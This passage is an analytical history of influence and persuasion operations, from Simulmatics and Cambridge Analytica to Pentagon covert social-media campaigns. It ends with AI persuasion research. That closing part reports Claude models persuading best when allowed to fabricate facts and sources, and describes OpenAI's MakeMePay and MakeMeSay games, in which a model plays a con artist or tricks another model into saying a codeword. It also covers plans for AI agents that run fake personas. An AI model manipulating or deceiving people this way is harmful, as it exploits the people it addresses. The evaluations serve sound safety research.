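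Westmoreland had also asked for advice on psychological warfare, and Deitchman's office assembled a group of well-known experts to give it. They reported that leaflets showing the Viet Cong as monsters did little good when readers knew the Viet Cong as relatives and friends, and that bombing villages undermined the government's claims to be protecting them. A reply signed by Westmoreland said that the report did not really answer the request and that the military was already doing what it recommended. Deitchman writes that the studies that did go ahead generally fitted the way the authorities were already fighting the war.

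### Riots and bankruptcy

Back in the United States, the firm tried to predict race riots. It issued "an unqualified prediction" of violence in Rochester, New York, at about 11 p.m. on Sunday 23 July. According to The New Republic, it is unclear whether a riot took place, although the firm insisted that one had and that the police had defused it. The prediction was hard to prove wrong, because if the night was quiet, the firm could say the police had prevented a riot. A single correct prediction would also have been weak evidence that the firm could forecast riots, because many American cities had them that summer.

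By then, students were also protesting at MIT against the firm and against Pool personally, according to the Computer History Museum's *The People Machine*. The firm ran out of work and went bankrupt in 1970.

Historians disagree about how much Simulmatics mattered. Lepore, in *If Then* (2020), presents its scientists as the forgotten grandfathers of Silicon Valley and compares the firm with Cambridge Analytica, which later sold psychological targeting to campaigns. But she also writes, in a passage quoted by GPB, "Data was scarce. Models were weak. Computers were slow." One of the reviews collected in Book Marks' *If Then* says she overstates the firm's role, and the evidence from the Kennedy campaign supports that criticism. Later companies had similar ambitions, but that doesn't show they learned their methods from Simulmatics.

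McKelvey (2026), in *SimPolitics*, describes finding a 1972 book on computers in political campaigns that mentioned Simulmatics only in a footnote. The book instead discussed databases and direct mail, which campaigns were using to decide whom to write to.

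## SCL Group and Cambridge Analytica

SCL Group was a British company that sold persuasion services to armed forces, governments and election campaigns. Its founder, Nigel Oakes, had worked in television production and advertising. In 1990 he set up the Behavioural Dynamics Institute to study group behaviour and how to change it, and in 1993 he founded SCL to sell the results. The firm worked on elections in developing countries, then sought military customers, and in 2005 it exhibited at Britain's largest arms fair. It set up Cambridge Analytica, its American election business, in 2013.

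The company stressed how much had been spent developing its method, though buyers could not tell from the spending whether the method worked. Powerbase's *Strategic Communication Laboratories* records an early claim on SCL's website that backers had spent $20 million. Tatham's *Target Audience Analysis* (2015), an article for a NATO magazine, gives the total as over $40 million and 25 years of work.

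Steve Tatham also wrote the fullest public description of the method, and he had a stake in it. He commanded the British Army's psychological operations group from 2010 to 2013 and then worked on information operations at the Ministry of Defence. While still a naval officer, he and Rowland, the institute's director, published a paper on audience analysis in Small Wars Journal. He left the forces in July 2014 and became director of operations at IOTA-Global, which taught the method alongside SCL.

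### Target audience analysis, step by step

In January 2012 Oakes lectured at the US State Department on common mistakes in influence campaigns. The Behavioural Dynamics Institute's *Nigel Oakes Lecture at CSCC, Department of State* lists four: trying to change attitudes instead of behaviour, aiming at individuals or market segments instead of real groups, broadcasting messages instead of using motives people already have, and relying on surveys to study the audience.

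SCL's alternative was target audience analysis, which divides a population into groups and looks for whatever is most likely to change each group's behaviour. In 2015 Tatham set out a six-step campaign in *Using Target Audience Analysis to Aid Strategic Level Decisionmaking*, a monograph for the U.S. Army War College. Applied to the town with the flood-barrier vote, it would run roughly like this:

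1. Researchers find out what residents do now and why. They might learn that tenants seldom vote because they expect landlords to get their way.
2. They work out which groups could change and what would trigger it, and they record current behaviour as a baseline.
3. They offer the client several strategies, with the cost, risk and likely effect of each.
4. They design the campaign.
5. They run it.
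6. They measure how far behaviour has moved from the baseline.

The second step takes most of the research. Tatham lists 29 components of a group's profile, only one of which covers current perceptions and attitudes. Another is "locus of control", or whether people think events depend on their own actions. Tenants who believe voting changes nothing will probably ignore even a convincing leaflet about the barrier. A third component, the credibility of the source, comes partly from Carl Hovland's work at Yale, which Tatham cites.

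Analysts then put the profile on a dashboard and mark each component green or red for a proposed strategy. Tatham's example is a group of "young unmarried males" aged 18 to 24 in an unnamed country. Appeals to national duty came out mostly green and financial aid mostly red. He writes that strategies can be modelled this way "to a very high degree of accuracy".

Parts of this are sensible. Tatham describes American soldiers in Baghdad who dropped leaflets telling children to stop throwing stones. Some of the children could not read them, and others took them as proof that throwing stones was working. The soldiers might have avoided these problems with a few conversations beforehand. Tatham is also right that people who hold a favourable opinion often don't act on it.

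But the coloured lights are predictions, and the last step tests them poorly because it compares the same group before and after a campaign, without a control group. Tatham says the method led to a Caribbean campaign that appealed to young women's fear of pregnancy instead of telling men to wear condoms, and that the campaign significantly reduced HIV transmission. This is plausible, but he does not compare the result with transmission in similar places that had no campaign. To test the dashboard, a government would have to try the "green" strategy in some randomly chosen districts and the "red" one in others.

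Even practitioners of target audience analysis (TAA) found it hard to define. *Crucial Questions about TAA* (Van den Berg and Wein, 2013) begins with the question of why everyone explained the method differently. Van den Berg and Wein wrote it as staff of the institute, which they said assisted its "commercial partner", SCL.

### What governments bought

The known contracts were small by defence standards. The British figures come from a Ministry of Defence spokesperson quoted in Middle East Eye's *Cambridge Analytica-linked data firm worked for UK military this year* (2018).

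| Customer | Date | Sum | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2009–10 | £125,000 and £30,000 | Data analysis |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2013 | No separate figure | Project Duco, a pilot study |
| UK Ministry of Defence | 2014–15 | £150,000 | Data analysis |
| UK Ministry of Defence | December 2017 to February 2018 | £42,000 | Data analysis |
| NATO's strategic communications centre, with Canadian money | 2015 | CAD 1 million | Training in the method |
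| US State Department | 2017–18 | $496,232 | Research on recruitment by Islamic State (ISIS) |

Project Duco matters most, because SCL's supporters treated it as the scientific test. Middle East Eye found it in a document released by the ministry's research laboratory. Researchers studied "young unmarried males" in a country so dangerous that they prepared with Google Earth images. The project is therefore almost certainly the source of Tatham's dashboard. Tatham writes that the ministry "properly validated and verified" the profiling of group behaviour in 2012–13. Neither he nor Middle East Eye reports how many predictions the ministry checked, how many came true, or whether a regional expert without the method would have done as well. "Validated" could mean that the forecasts were accurate, or only that the researchers had followed their own procedure.

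In one of his last tasks at the ministry, Tatham also sorted audience research into three tiers: desk research at the bottom, soldiers' conversations with locals in the middle, and a "scientifically verified" method carried out in the country and in its language at the top. NATO StratCom COE, the alliance's centre in Riga, then bought a course in top-tier analysis. According to its announcement, Canada's contribution would let the centre acquire the institute's method through a course for trainers, and a second phase would build similar skills in Ukraine, Moldova and Georgia. Tatham expected more than 20 students for eight weeks in the summer of 2015. SCL and IOTA-Global supplied the course. At the time, Tatham was both IOTA-Global's director of operations and the centre's contracted expert on the subject. No public evaluation shows whether the graduates' campaigns did better than anyone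 else's.

The American contract is the best documented. The Center for Public Integrity's *Cambridge Analytica parent hired by State Department to target terrorist propaganda* draws on records its reporters obtained under freedom of information law. The State Department's Global Engagement Center wanted to make ISIS recruitment propaganda less effective, so it asked SCL to interview a representative sample of at least 50, and preferably 75, potential recruits across Europe, the former Soviet Union and the Middle East. SCL would use the interviews to identify the messages and messengers that could change a recruit's mind.

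That works out to between $6,600 and $9,900 per interview if the whole sum was spent on interviewing. Potential ISIS recruits are hard to find, so the price may have been reasonable. With 75 people, chance alone can easily make a percentage 11 points too high or too low, and the sample had to cover three regions. Interviews like these can suggest ideas for a campaign, but they can't show that the campaign works.

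The department gave SCL the job without competitive bidding, on the grounds that it had special capabilities in "designing influence campaigns that work". In the contract, the department also asked SCL to design the framework for judging its own success. The Center for Public Integrity reports no evaluation among the records. In September 2017, Bastien Corbeil asked the department for any performance assessments, and was told the following January that about 11,000 requests were waiting (*SCL Contracts*, 2017). Snopes (2018) reported that the year-long contract was winding down by 20 March 2018.

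### Personality scores from Facebook

Christopher Wylie, SCL's research director from 2013 to 2014, told a House of Commons committee that the firm had wanted new digital methods to pass on to clients, "whether that is political or military". Cambridge Analytica's version abandoned one of Oakes's rules by targeting individuals, sorted by the five traits that personality psychologists commonly measure: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, showed how this might work for gun rights at a conference in New York in September 2016. Anxious voters would see an image of a burglar breaking a window, and traditional voters would see a father and son hunting.

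Most of what is known about the data comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, which described how the scores were made in the letter that closed its investigation (ICO, 2020). Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, built a Facebook app with a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it, and it also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people by Facebook's estimate. Kogan used the quiz answers and the pages people had "liked" to model personality, then applied the model to friends who had not taken the quiz. In June 2014 his company agreed to sell the results to SCL. The two firms matched the results by name, date of birth and location to records on about 30 million American voters.

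The abuse of data is well established. After Facebook refused Kogan's request for extended access, he kept harvesting data for commercial purposes during a grace period. Facebook later paid a £500,000 fine. A court fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an order from the regulator, and Nix accepted a seven-year ban from running companies.

The regulator found much less evidence for the claims about the product. SCL advertised "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans", which the ICO thought may have been an exaggeration. The ICO's partial list of the firm's files from September 2015 supports that view. A person in all the main files would have had about 4,100 data points, and the Facebook files could have covered at most 30 million people. Only ten data points per person were psychological.

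The ICO also saw no proprietary technology. SCL's analysts mostly downloaded free, widely used software and tried different models until one predicted well. A model chosen this way often predicts less well for new people. Given enough details about 200 residents of the flood-barrier town, a computer can find some combination, such as owning a blue car and a dog, that happens to pick out nearly all the opponents of the tax, but the pattern will fail on the next 200. The ICO judged that SCL's accuracy on new people was "likely much lower" than on the people whose data it had used to build the models. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about what the company's leaders were telling the public.

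Better-documented research suggests what was possible at the time. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted personality from the Facebook likes of about 58,000 volunteers. The predictions correlated with the volunteers' questionnaire scores at roughly 0.3 to 0.4. At that level, a guess about whether someone is more or less extraverted than average is right about 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

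Errors like that remove most of the benefit of matching. Suppose a leaflet written for a resident's personality raises support for the flood barrier by 5 points and one written for the opposite personality raises it by 3. Handing them out at random raises support by an average of 4 points, perfect sorting raises it by 5, and sorting that is right 60 percent of the time raises it by 4.2.

### What the investigations could and could not settle

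Many newspapers reported the letter as clearing the firm. Byline Times (2020) objected that it was a letter of limited scope and not an official report. The headlines were about the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, in which the ICO found no involvement by the company beyond some early work on party membership data. This finding did not cover the company's conduct in America. The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of the data or models in the 2016 presidential election, but could not determine which Kogan data, if any, was used in any particular part of a campaign. Several senior figures had refused to be interviewed, and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged.

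The House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee had published *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2019) twenty months earlier. The committee wanted regulation of the strategic communications industry and, according to a summary by the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe (2019), warned that other companies were doing the same work as SCL. These are arguments about conduct, and they hold whether or not SCL's product worked. The committee relied on witnesses and documents, which can establish what a firm did with data but not how many votes it changed.

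Campaign staff who had seen Cambridge Analytica's product were mostly unimpressed. In March 2017, Nicholas Confessore and Danny Hakim of *The New York Times* reported on an early test for Ted Cruz's campaign for the 2016 Republican nomination. More than half of the Oklahoma voters whom the firm had identified as Cruz supporters favoured someone else, and the campaign stopped using the firm's data after the South Carolina primary. Company executives also conceded that they had not used personality profiles for Donald Trump. Brad Parscale, who ran Trump's digital campaign, later told *60 Minutes* that he did not think such profiling worked.

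These witnesses also had interests, since losing campaigns tend to blame their contractors and winning ones tend to credit their own staff. The Oklahoma test is still better evidence than the company's sales pitches, because somebody checked the predictions against what voters said.

### Does matching a message to a person work?

A more competent firm than Cambridge Analytica might have made psychological targeting work. The best-known evidence that it can work is *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which describes three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers aimed advertisements at users who liked pages popular with, for example, extraverts or introverts. A beauty retailer's advertisement for extraverts read "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)",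 and the version for introverts said that beauty doesn't have to shout. Advertisements matched to users' personalities drew up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases than mismatched or general ones.

The percentages are large because the starting figures are tiny. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million women and led to 390 purchases. If the matched and mismatched groups were about the same size, matching raised purchases from roughly 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 women, or one extra sale for every 20,000 women. That can be profitable for a retailer, but persuading someone to buy a cosmetic is very different from persuading them to vote for a different party.

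Even this gain is uncertain. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, pointed out that Matz and colleagues had not controlled who saw each advertisement. Facebook's software shows an advertisement to the people it predicts will respond. Among the extraverts, it might have shown one version to keener shoppers, and the gap in sales would then partly reflect who saw each version. Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. They may be right, but ruling it out would have required random assignment, which the advertising system they used did not provide.

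*Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting* (Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2023) was a randomised study of political persuasion. The researchers first tested many advertisements on policy issues and trained a model to predict which would work best on which kinds of people. They then compared targeted advertisements with simpler strategies, such as showing everyone the advertisement that had done best overall. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, targeting beat the alternatives by 70 percent or more on average. If the simpler strategy moved opinion by 3 points, for example, targeting would move it by about 5.

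That advantage is bigger than many sceptics of Cambridge Analytica would have guessed, but it appeared mainly on one of the two issues tested, and it was smaller in a second study, where the model also chose which issue to raise. The researchers found no extra benefit from using more than one personal characteristic to choose the advertisement. A campaign could therefore get the whole measured gain from something like party membership, which American campaigns often have already, and the 5,000 data points would have been mostly wasted. The campaign would still need money to test its advertisements first.

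### When an AI writes the message

Advertisers have always had to write each version of a message by hand, which limits how finely they can target. Language models remove that limit. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, a preregistered experiment with 8,587 participants, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, participants' own answers about their demographics and politics. The model wrote each person a message on one of four political issues. Messages that used the personal data moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, and generic ones moved it by 6.20. Chance could easily have produced that gap, so the result is best read as no detectable benefit from personalising. Inaccurate profiles can't explain the lack of benefit, because the data came from the participants themselves.

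Other experiments have found more support for tailoring messages to people's psychological traits. Matz and colleagues tested this again in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), with 1,788 people across seven small studies, and found that messages ChatGPT had tailored were more influential than untailored ones. However, several of their measures were people's own ratings of a message, and a message can seem persuasive without changing the reader's mind.

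Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) tested conversations instead of single messages in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate online with either a human or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts such as its opponent's age, education and politics, it was more persuasive than humans in 64 percent of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it did not clearly beat the humans. This suggests personal data helped, but comparing each version of GPT-4 with humans is weaker evidence than comparing the two versions directly. In a much larger 2025 study, the UK's AI Security Institute found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than one percentage point on average.

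Personalisation probably helps a little, with a gain that varies by topic, and most of the effect probably comes from the quality of the general argument. Nearly all of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier and gave them a few facts about each person. None tested an assistant that had read someone's email for a year, which would know far more.

### Military contracts as proof

SCL had no published trials to cite, so it cited its customers instead. By February 2016, its election business was telling campaigns on its website that British and American government agencies had approved or endorsed its method. The same argument worked on governments. A State Department spokesperson told Middle East Eye that the department had hired SCL partly because of its record of similar work for the British government and the Pentagon. Tracy, in *U.S. State Department confirms contract with Facebook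 scandal firm*, quotes an official making much the same point. Each contract became a reason for the next, although it proved only that an earlier official had agreed to pay. Secrecy helped SCL, because a customer who heard that a defence ministry had validated the method could not easily ask to see the results.

After the scandal broke in March 2018, critics repeated the firm's credentials as accusations. *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* describes SCL as a military contractor in a field that "weaponises information". Wylie told Canadian MPs, in remarks recorded by openparliament.ca (2018), that military information operations start with target audience analysis, which looks for weaknesses in what a target knows. SCL could have used most of these descriptions in its own marketing. Wylie had helped to build the system and was right about the data, which made his claims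 about its power easy to believe, but he was in no better position than Nix to measure that power.

Listeners who heard the method called "military-grade" learned who had bought it and were left to assume that it worked. The warnings also served as advertising, as Eugene Burdick's novel about Simulmatics had. SCL and Cambridge Analytica announced in May 2018 that they were closing. The Center for Public Integrity reported that within months, many former SCL employees had formed a new company, Auspex International, to offer "ethically based" consulting in the Middle East and Africa.

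## The Pentagon's online influence campaigns and their evaluation

SCL was a small supplier in a large market. The US Defense Department was spending more than $250 million a year to inform, influence and persuade foreign audiences, according to the RAND publication *Assessing and Evaluating Department of Defense Efforts to Inform, Influence, and Persuade* (Paul, 2017). Part of that work had moved from leaflets to social media, where an operator in Florida could write directly to a possible Islamic State recruit in Syria. Social media also gave commanders running totals of messages, likes and followers, which leaflet drops could not provide. Those totals were poor evidence of persuasion, and insiders said that staff in one programme inflated them.

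### WebOps

US Central Command, which covers the Middle East and Central Asia, used a programme called WebOps to try to talk people out of joining Islamic State. Most of what the public knows about it comes from a January 2017 Associated Press investigation, which CBS News carried as *US Military Botches Online Fight Against Islamic State*. Colsa, an Alabama contractor, ran the programme in Tampa with about 120 people, many of them Arabic specialists. The staff searched social media for people who seemed open to recruitment, contacted them under invented identities and argued against joining.

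Current and former workers told the Associated Press that many of their colleagues were not up to the job. Translators confused the Arabic words for "salad" and "authority", and people online mocked the resulting "Palestinian salad". The Arabic team focused on Syria, Iraq and Yemen, but for most of Colsa's time in charge it had no Syrian or Yemeni staff. Readers could often tell from the wording that a writer was not local.

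Colsa also judged the results. Its scoring team read the exchanges and rated whether a target's comments reflected militant or more tolerant views. Three former members of the team said a manager had encouraged them to record progress even when there was none. One of them said her manager wanted the reports to show some progress but not too much, because militancy had to look dangerous enough to justify more funding.

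Workers also described how staff inflated the number of "engagements", or contacts with possible recruits. They could program a tweet to go separately to each person on a list every five minutes until the next day. At 288 rounds in 24 hours, a tweet sent to 18 people would produce 5,184 engagements. One former employee said managers took such figures to weekly briefings with Central Command officers.

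The strongest evidence against the scores is an unclassified report, because it does not depend on anonymous staff. More than 40 Defense Department data specialists visited in 2014 and found that any two analysts had only a 69 percent chance of agreeing on how to score an engagement. One of the specialists said useful conclusions required at least 90 percent.

As a simplified example, suppose analysts sort each target as "militant" or "softened", and each analyst makes mistakes independently and equally often in both directions. Agreement of 69 percent then means each analyst is right about 81 percent of the time. If none of 100 targets had softened, an analyst would still mark about 19 of them as softened. A real rise of 10 percentage points in the share of softened targets would show up as only about 6. Random mistakes like these make real progress look smaller, while pressure from a manager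 can lead analysts to report progress that never happened.

Even perfect scoring would not have given WebOps a control group. WebOps picked its targets one by one, so its managers could have contacted a random half of them and left the rest alone. That would have been far easier than withholding leaflets from half an army. The Associated Press does not describe WebOps running such a test.

The specialists recommended outside oversight. "You shouldn't grade your own homework," one of them told the Associated Press. He said he took this to Colonel Victor Garcia, who ran the division in charge of WebOps until July 2016. According to the specialist, an officer under Garcia replied that constant assessment would distract staff from engaging the enemy. Garcia disputed this account but did not say what he had done about the specialists' concerns. He said the data received enough scrutiny and the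 programme was succeeding. Central Command declined to comment.

After a House committee opened an inquiry, Colsa said it would welcome the chance to share the programme's "success", according to Military Times' *Congress probes Islamic State counter propaganda operations* (2017). Colsa also said its contract barred it from releasing any information without government approval, so outsiders could not check the claim.

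The Associated Press also reported a whistleblower's accusation that Garcia had steered a separate contract for psychological operations, worth up to $500 million, to a team that included a friend's firm. Garcia denied this, and the government's procurement agency said it had handled the award properly. The whistleblower was a senior manager at a losing bidder, so this accusation needs more caution than the complaints about scoring.

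### What evaluators had advised

Two Pentagon offices had already sponsored a desk reference on these problems, in which Paul, Yeats and colleagues (2015) explained how to assess influence work. They recommended setting measurable goals during planning, collecting baseline data, and stating an explicit theory of how each activity would lead to its objective. They also distinguished between measures of exposure, attitudes and behaviour. In the later RAND guide, Paul advised planners to work backwards from the objective and to choose measures that could detect failure as well as success.

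The table applies these distinctions to the flood-barrier leaflet and to three military campaigns, two of which come later in this section.

| Measure | Flood-barrier leaflet | WebOps | Covert accounts removed in 2022 | Philippines vaccine campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Leaflets delivered | "Engagements", which staff reportedly inflated | Hundreds of thousands of tweets | Posts from at least 300 accounts |
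| Reach | Residents who read one | No reliable figure | Mostly tiny followings | Tens of thousands of followers, views unknown |
| Attitude | Support for the tax | Scores by the contractor's own staff | No measurement | No measurement |
| Behaviour | Votes for the tax | No measurement | No measurement | National vaccination figures only |

RAND's desk reference also separates "program failure", in which staff do not carry out the plan properly, from "theory failure", in which they do but the audience does not respond as expected. We can't learn from WebOps whether arguing with recruits works, because operators who wrote poor Arabic never tested the idea properly.

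Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), also examined these activities, but the public can't read its main findings. Its 2015 report on the oversight of WebOps is classified. GAO's *Restricted Reports* gives only the title of an October 2019 report, "Information Operations: DOD Should Improve Leadership and Integration Efforts".

### DARPA's research

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started two programmes in 2011. One of them, Social Media in Strategic Communication, had a budget of about $42 million. Its researchers were meant to detect online persuasion campaigns, trace how ideas spread and help the military counter hostile messages. They published many academic papers, many of them about detection and spread. In a four-week contest in early 2015, six teams tried to identify automated accounts that were trying to influence a discussion on Twitter. The organisers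 already knew which accounts these were, so they could score the teams objectively, which nobody could do with WebOps. But the contest didn't measure whether anyone believed the bots.

The other programme, Narrative Networks, studied how stories affect the brain. In one DARPA-funded experiment, researchers at Georgia Tech scanned people's brains while they watched suspenseful film scenes with flashing patterns around the edge of the screen. As the suspense rose, the viewers' brains responded less to the patterns, which suggests that suspense narrows attention. This doesn't show that suspenseful films change beliefs. The soldiers who watched *The Battle of Britain* paid enough attention to learn its facts, but they didn't become keener to fight.

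### "Unheard Voice"

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts that promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. They gave data to Graphika, a company that maps social networks, and to the Stanford Internet Observatory. The two groups' report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), describes invented people with computer-generated faces, sham news outlets and petitions, tactics much like those of the Russian and Chinese operations the same researchers had studied before.

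The researchers did not name an organisation behind the accounts. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022), published that November, linked the network to "individuals associated with the US military". The Pentagon's spokesman had earlier confirmed a review of its psychological operations but cautioned against assuming that the Defense Department ran the accounts, Malay Mail (2022) reported.

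Hardly anyone responded to the posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, so at least 51 percent of the tweets received no likes and at least 98 percent were never retweeted. Only 19 percent of the covert accounts and pages had more than 1,000 followers, and some of those followers were probably fake. Several Central Asian pages gained thousands of followers within weeks of opening and then lost many of them, possibly because Facebook deleted fake accounts. Four Telegram channels aimed at Iranians had 1, 4, 48 and 57 subscribers. About 22,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's Facebook pages, and about 12,000 followed at least one of its Instagram accounts. The network's operators had spent only about $2,500 on Facebook advertising.

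Two Facebook videos from the Central Asian group were exceptions, with hundreds of thousands of views. One was about Kyrgyzstan's reported ban on Russian war symbols. The other showed an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert, so its popularity did little to advance American foreign policy.

The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data openly declared a connection to the US military. This suggests that propaganda doesn't have to hide its source to attract followers, although the open accounts may have had more time or money to build an audience than covert ones.

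Low engagement is good evidence of small reach. Platforms tend to show people posts that others have reacted to, so a post without likes usually reaches few people, and it can't directly persuade those who never see it. But likes don't measure how many people changed their minds. Suppose 20,000 residents of a city see a post about a flood-barrier tax, ten of them like it, and 1 percent change their minds. The post has persuaded 200 people. Another post might get 5,000 likes from people who already supported the tax and persuade nobody. In Iran, readers who agree with criticism of the government also have good reason not to say so in public. So these campaigns probably changed few minds, but likes and follower counts are not enough to estimate how many.

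### The anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines

In 2024 Reuters revealed that some of the military's fake accounts had spread fear of Chinese vaccines during the pandemic. The investigation, carried by Interaksyon as *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), identified at least 300 accounts on X that posed as Filipinos. They posted that masks, test kits and vaccines from China were fake or untrustworthy. Central Command ran a similar campaign aimed at Muslim countries, based on the claim that the vaccines contained pork gelatin.

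The military's campaign against China's vaccine began in spring 2020 and ended in mid-2021. At least six senior American diplomats objected to it. In summer 2020, Facebook executives warned the Pentagon that the company's staff had easily identified the military's accounts. The White House ordered the military to stop in spring 2021, though some posts continued for months. A senior defence official admitted to Reuters that the military had secretly disparaged the vaccine. A Pentagon spokeswoman pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for spreading the virus.

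The campaign could plausibly have caused harm, because Sinovac's vaccine, which the World Health Organization had approved, was the main one available in the Philippines for about a year. In June 2021 fewer than 2 percent of Filipinos were fully vaccinated, and President Rodrigo Duterte, frustrated, threatened to jail people who refused vaccination.

But that low figure doesn't measure the campaign's effect. Vaccination had begun only about three months earlier, and rich countries had bought up much of the world's supply. Many Filipinos also distrusted vaccines after a scare over a dengue vaccine introduced in 2016, and many distrusted China for other reasons. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died because of them.

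The effect could also have been serious but too small to show up in any national statistic. If the posts reached 50,000 real Filipinos and put 1 percent of them off vaccination, 500 people in a country of 114 million would have gone unvaccinated. Some of them might have died, but no survey would have detected the change.

The military had little reason to look for such harm. One senior officer told Reuters that those involved had not considered public health and were looking for ways to "drag China through the mud". In a later audit, the Pentagon criticised the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for hiding the accounts badly, and military leaders for controlling their contractors too loosely. Reuters reports no findings from the audit on whether the posts changed anyone's opinion of China. In February 2024, General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to keep providing clandestine influence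 services.

### Buying an audience

The Pentagon tightened its rules after 2022, and its methods seem to have changed too. DiResta (2026), who had worked on the Stanford investigation, followed up reporting by Sam Biddle of The Intercept. Her *Fewer Bots, More Ads* traces a network of seven news-style websites that she links to the Pentagon. The two sites Biddle examined disclose American government funding in a few vague words but do not mention the military. General Dynamics IT buys Google advertisements for all seven, though DiResta notes that this alone doesn't prove who commissions or edits the sites.

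The main X accounts for these sites received more than 67 million views. Most came from *Entorno Diario*, a site for Latin America that has since closed. Its Spanish account averaged about 247,000 views per post, while its English account averaged 18 for similar material. DiResta infers that somebody paid to promote the Spanish posts, because the accounts had few followers and views fell to almost nothing between bursts.

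The content had changed less than the distribution. DiResta checked 42 of *Entorno Diario*'s articles and found only one major factual error, but the site consistently chose stories hostile to China. One article linked a murder in Bogotá to a Chinese company's late delivery of a hospital, because the victim had been taken to a more distant hospital. Some suspicious readers asked Grok, X's chatbot, whether particular claims were true. None of the replies DiResta reviewed mentioned that the American government was paying for the site.

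Paid promotion gives posts the reach that the earlier accounts lacked. But view counts don't measure belief, since a "view" may mean only that a post went past on someone's screen. Advertising would make a proper test fairly easy, because a military contractor could use a control group, as the researchers who ran prebunking videos on YouTube did. DiResta found no sign of how, or whether, anyone evaluates these campaigns.

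### The demand for AI

So far, the public evidence of AI in these American campaigns is modest: computer-generated faces in 2022 and, more recently, an artificial newscaster on Instagram. The military wants much more. In 2024 The Intercept reported that American special operations forces wanted technology to create convincing fake online personas. In August 2025 it reported that US Special Operations Command wanted teams of AI agents that could increase the scale of influence operations and "suppress dissenting arguments". These requests are good evidence of what the command hopes to buy, but not that a supplier can deliver it or that it would change anyone's mind.

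Language models could fix one of WebOps's weaknesses. They write fluent Arabic, and a few operators could use them to hold thousands of conversations at once. They could also score the replies faster than people can, and the specialists who visited in 2014 already thought computers would be at least as accurate as the analysts. But if one contractor supplied both the model that writes the arguments and the model that scores the replies, it would still be evaluating its own work.

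The best-known foreign example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described a cache of its internal documents. The documents set out a system for collecting personal data, building psychological profiles and using AI to run lifelike accounts that adapt to their targets. The researchers said the company had worked on influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had gathered data on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied running such operations.

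Internal documents are more reliable than a brochure as evidence of what a company has built and whom it has studied, but they can also contain plans and sales pitches. Cambridge Analytica had collected data on millions of Americans but exaggerated what it could do with the data. The Vanderbilt researchers' account includes no test of whether GoLaxy's system changed anyone's mind.

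## How AI developers test their models for persuasion and manipulation

SCL and the contractors behind WebOps sold persuasion with little evidence that it worked. The companies that build the most capable AI models instead want to know whether a model could manipulate people once the public can use it. They run experiments in which the model tries to persuade either people or a second AI model.

### Rating arguments

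In April 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for exploring space, and wrote a claim on each side. Participants rated a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 7 (completely support), read an argument of about 250 words in favour of it, and rated it again. Claude models wrote some of the arguments and participants wrote the others, with a bonus for the most persuasive author. The study had 3,832 participants.

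Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time, raised support about as much as the human writers did, and newer models raised it more than older ones of the same class. Most readers either kept their rating or raised it by one point. The models wrote under four instructions, and the most effective one allowed them to make up facts and sources.

Anthropic had no control group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. As a check, it showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and their ratings hardly moved. This makes careless answering an unlikely explanation for the changes on other claims, but it doesn't rule out a demand effect, in which people change their ratings to please the researchers. Someone doing this can easily go from 4 to 5 on whether governments should regulate AI companions, but would feel foolish denying that water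 freezes at 0°C. The comparison between Claude and the human writers is sounder, because readers of both felt the same pressure. It is less informative about skilled persuaders, since the human writers were not experts.

OpenAI has tested its models' persuasiveness using posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Kowatek's *OpenAI used this subreddit to test AI persuasion* reports that the company described the test in the system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and behaviour) for o3-mini, a model from early 2025. The models wrote replies to real posts, and human evaluators judged how persuasive these were compared with Reddit users' replies. The result in the title of Kowatek's *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit* is weaker than it sounds, because the people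 who had posted the opinions never saw the AI's replies. The test therefore measured how persuasive a reply looked to a third person. Many Reddit replies are also written quickly, which makes them an easy comparison.

OpenAI also reported two games in 2024 in which the tested model tries to manipulate another AI model. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) later adapted both and set out the rules. In MakeMePay, the tested model plays a con artist and the other model plays a person holding $100. The score is the average amount the con artist gets. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has to make the other one say a secret codeword. It wins if the other model says the word before it does and then can't guess which word it was. Neither game has a human play the tested model's role, so the scores only show how models compare with each other.

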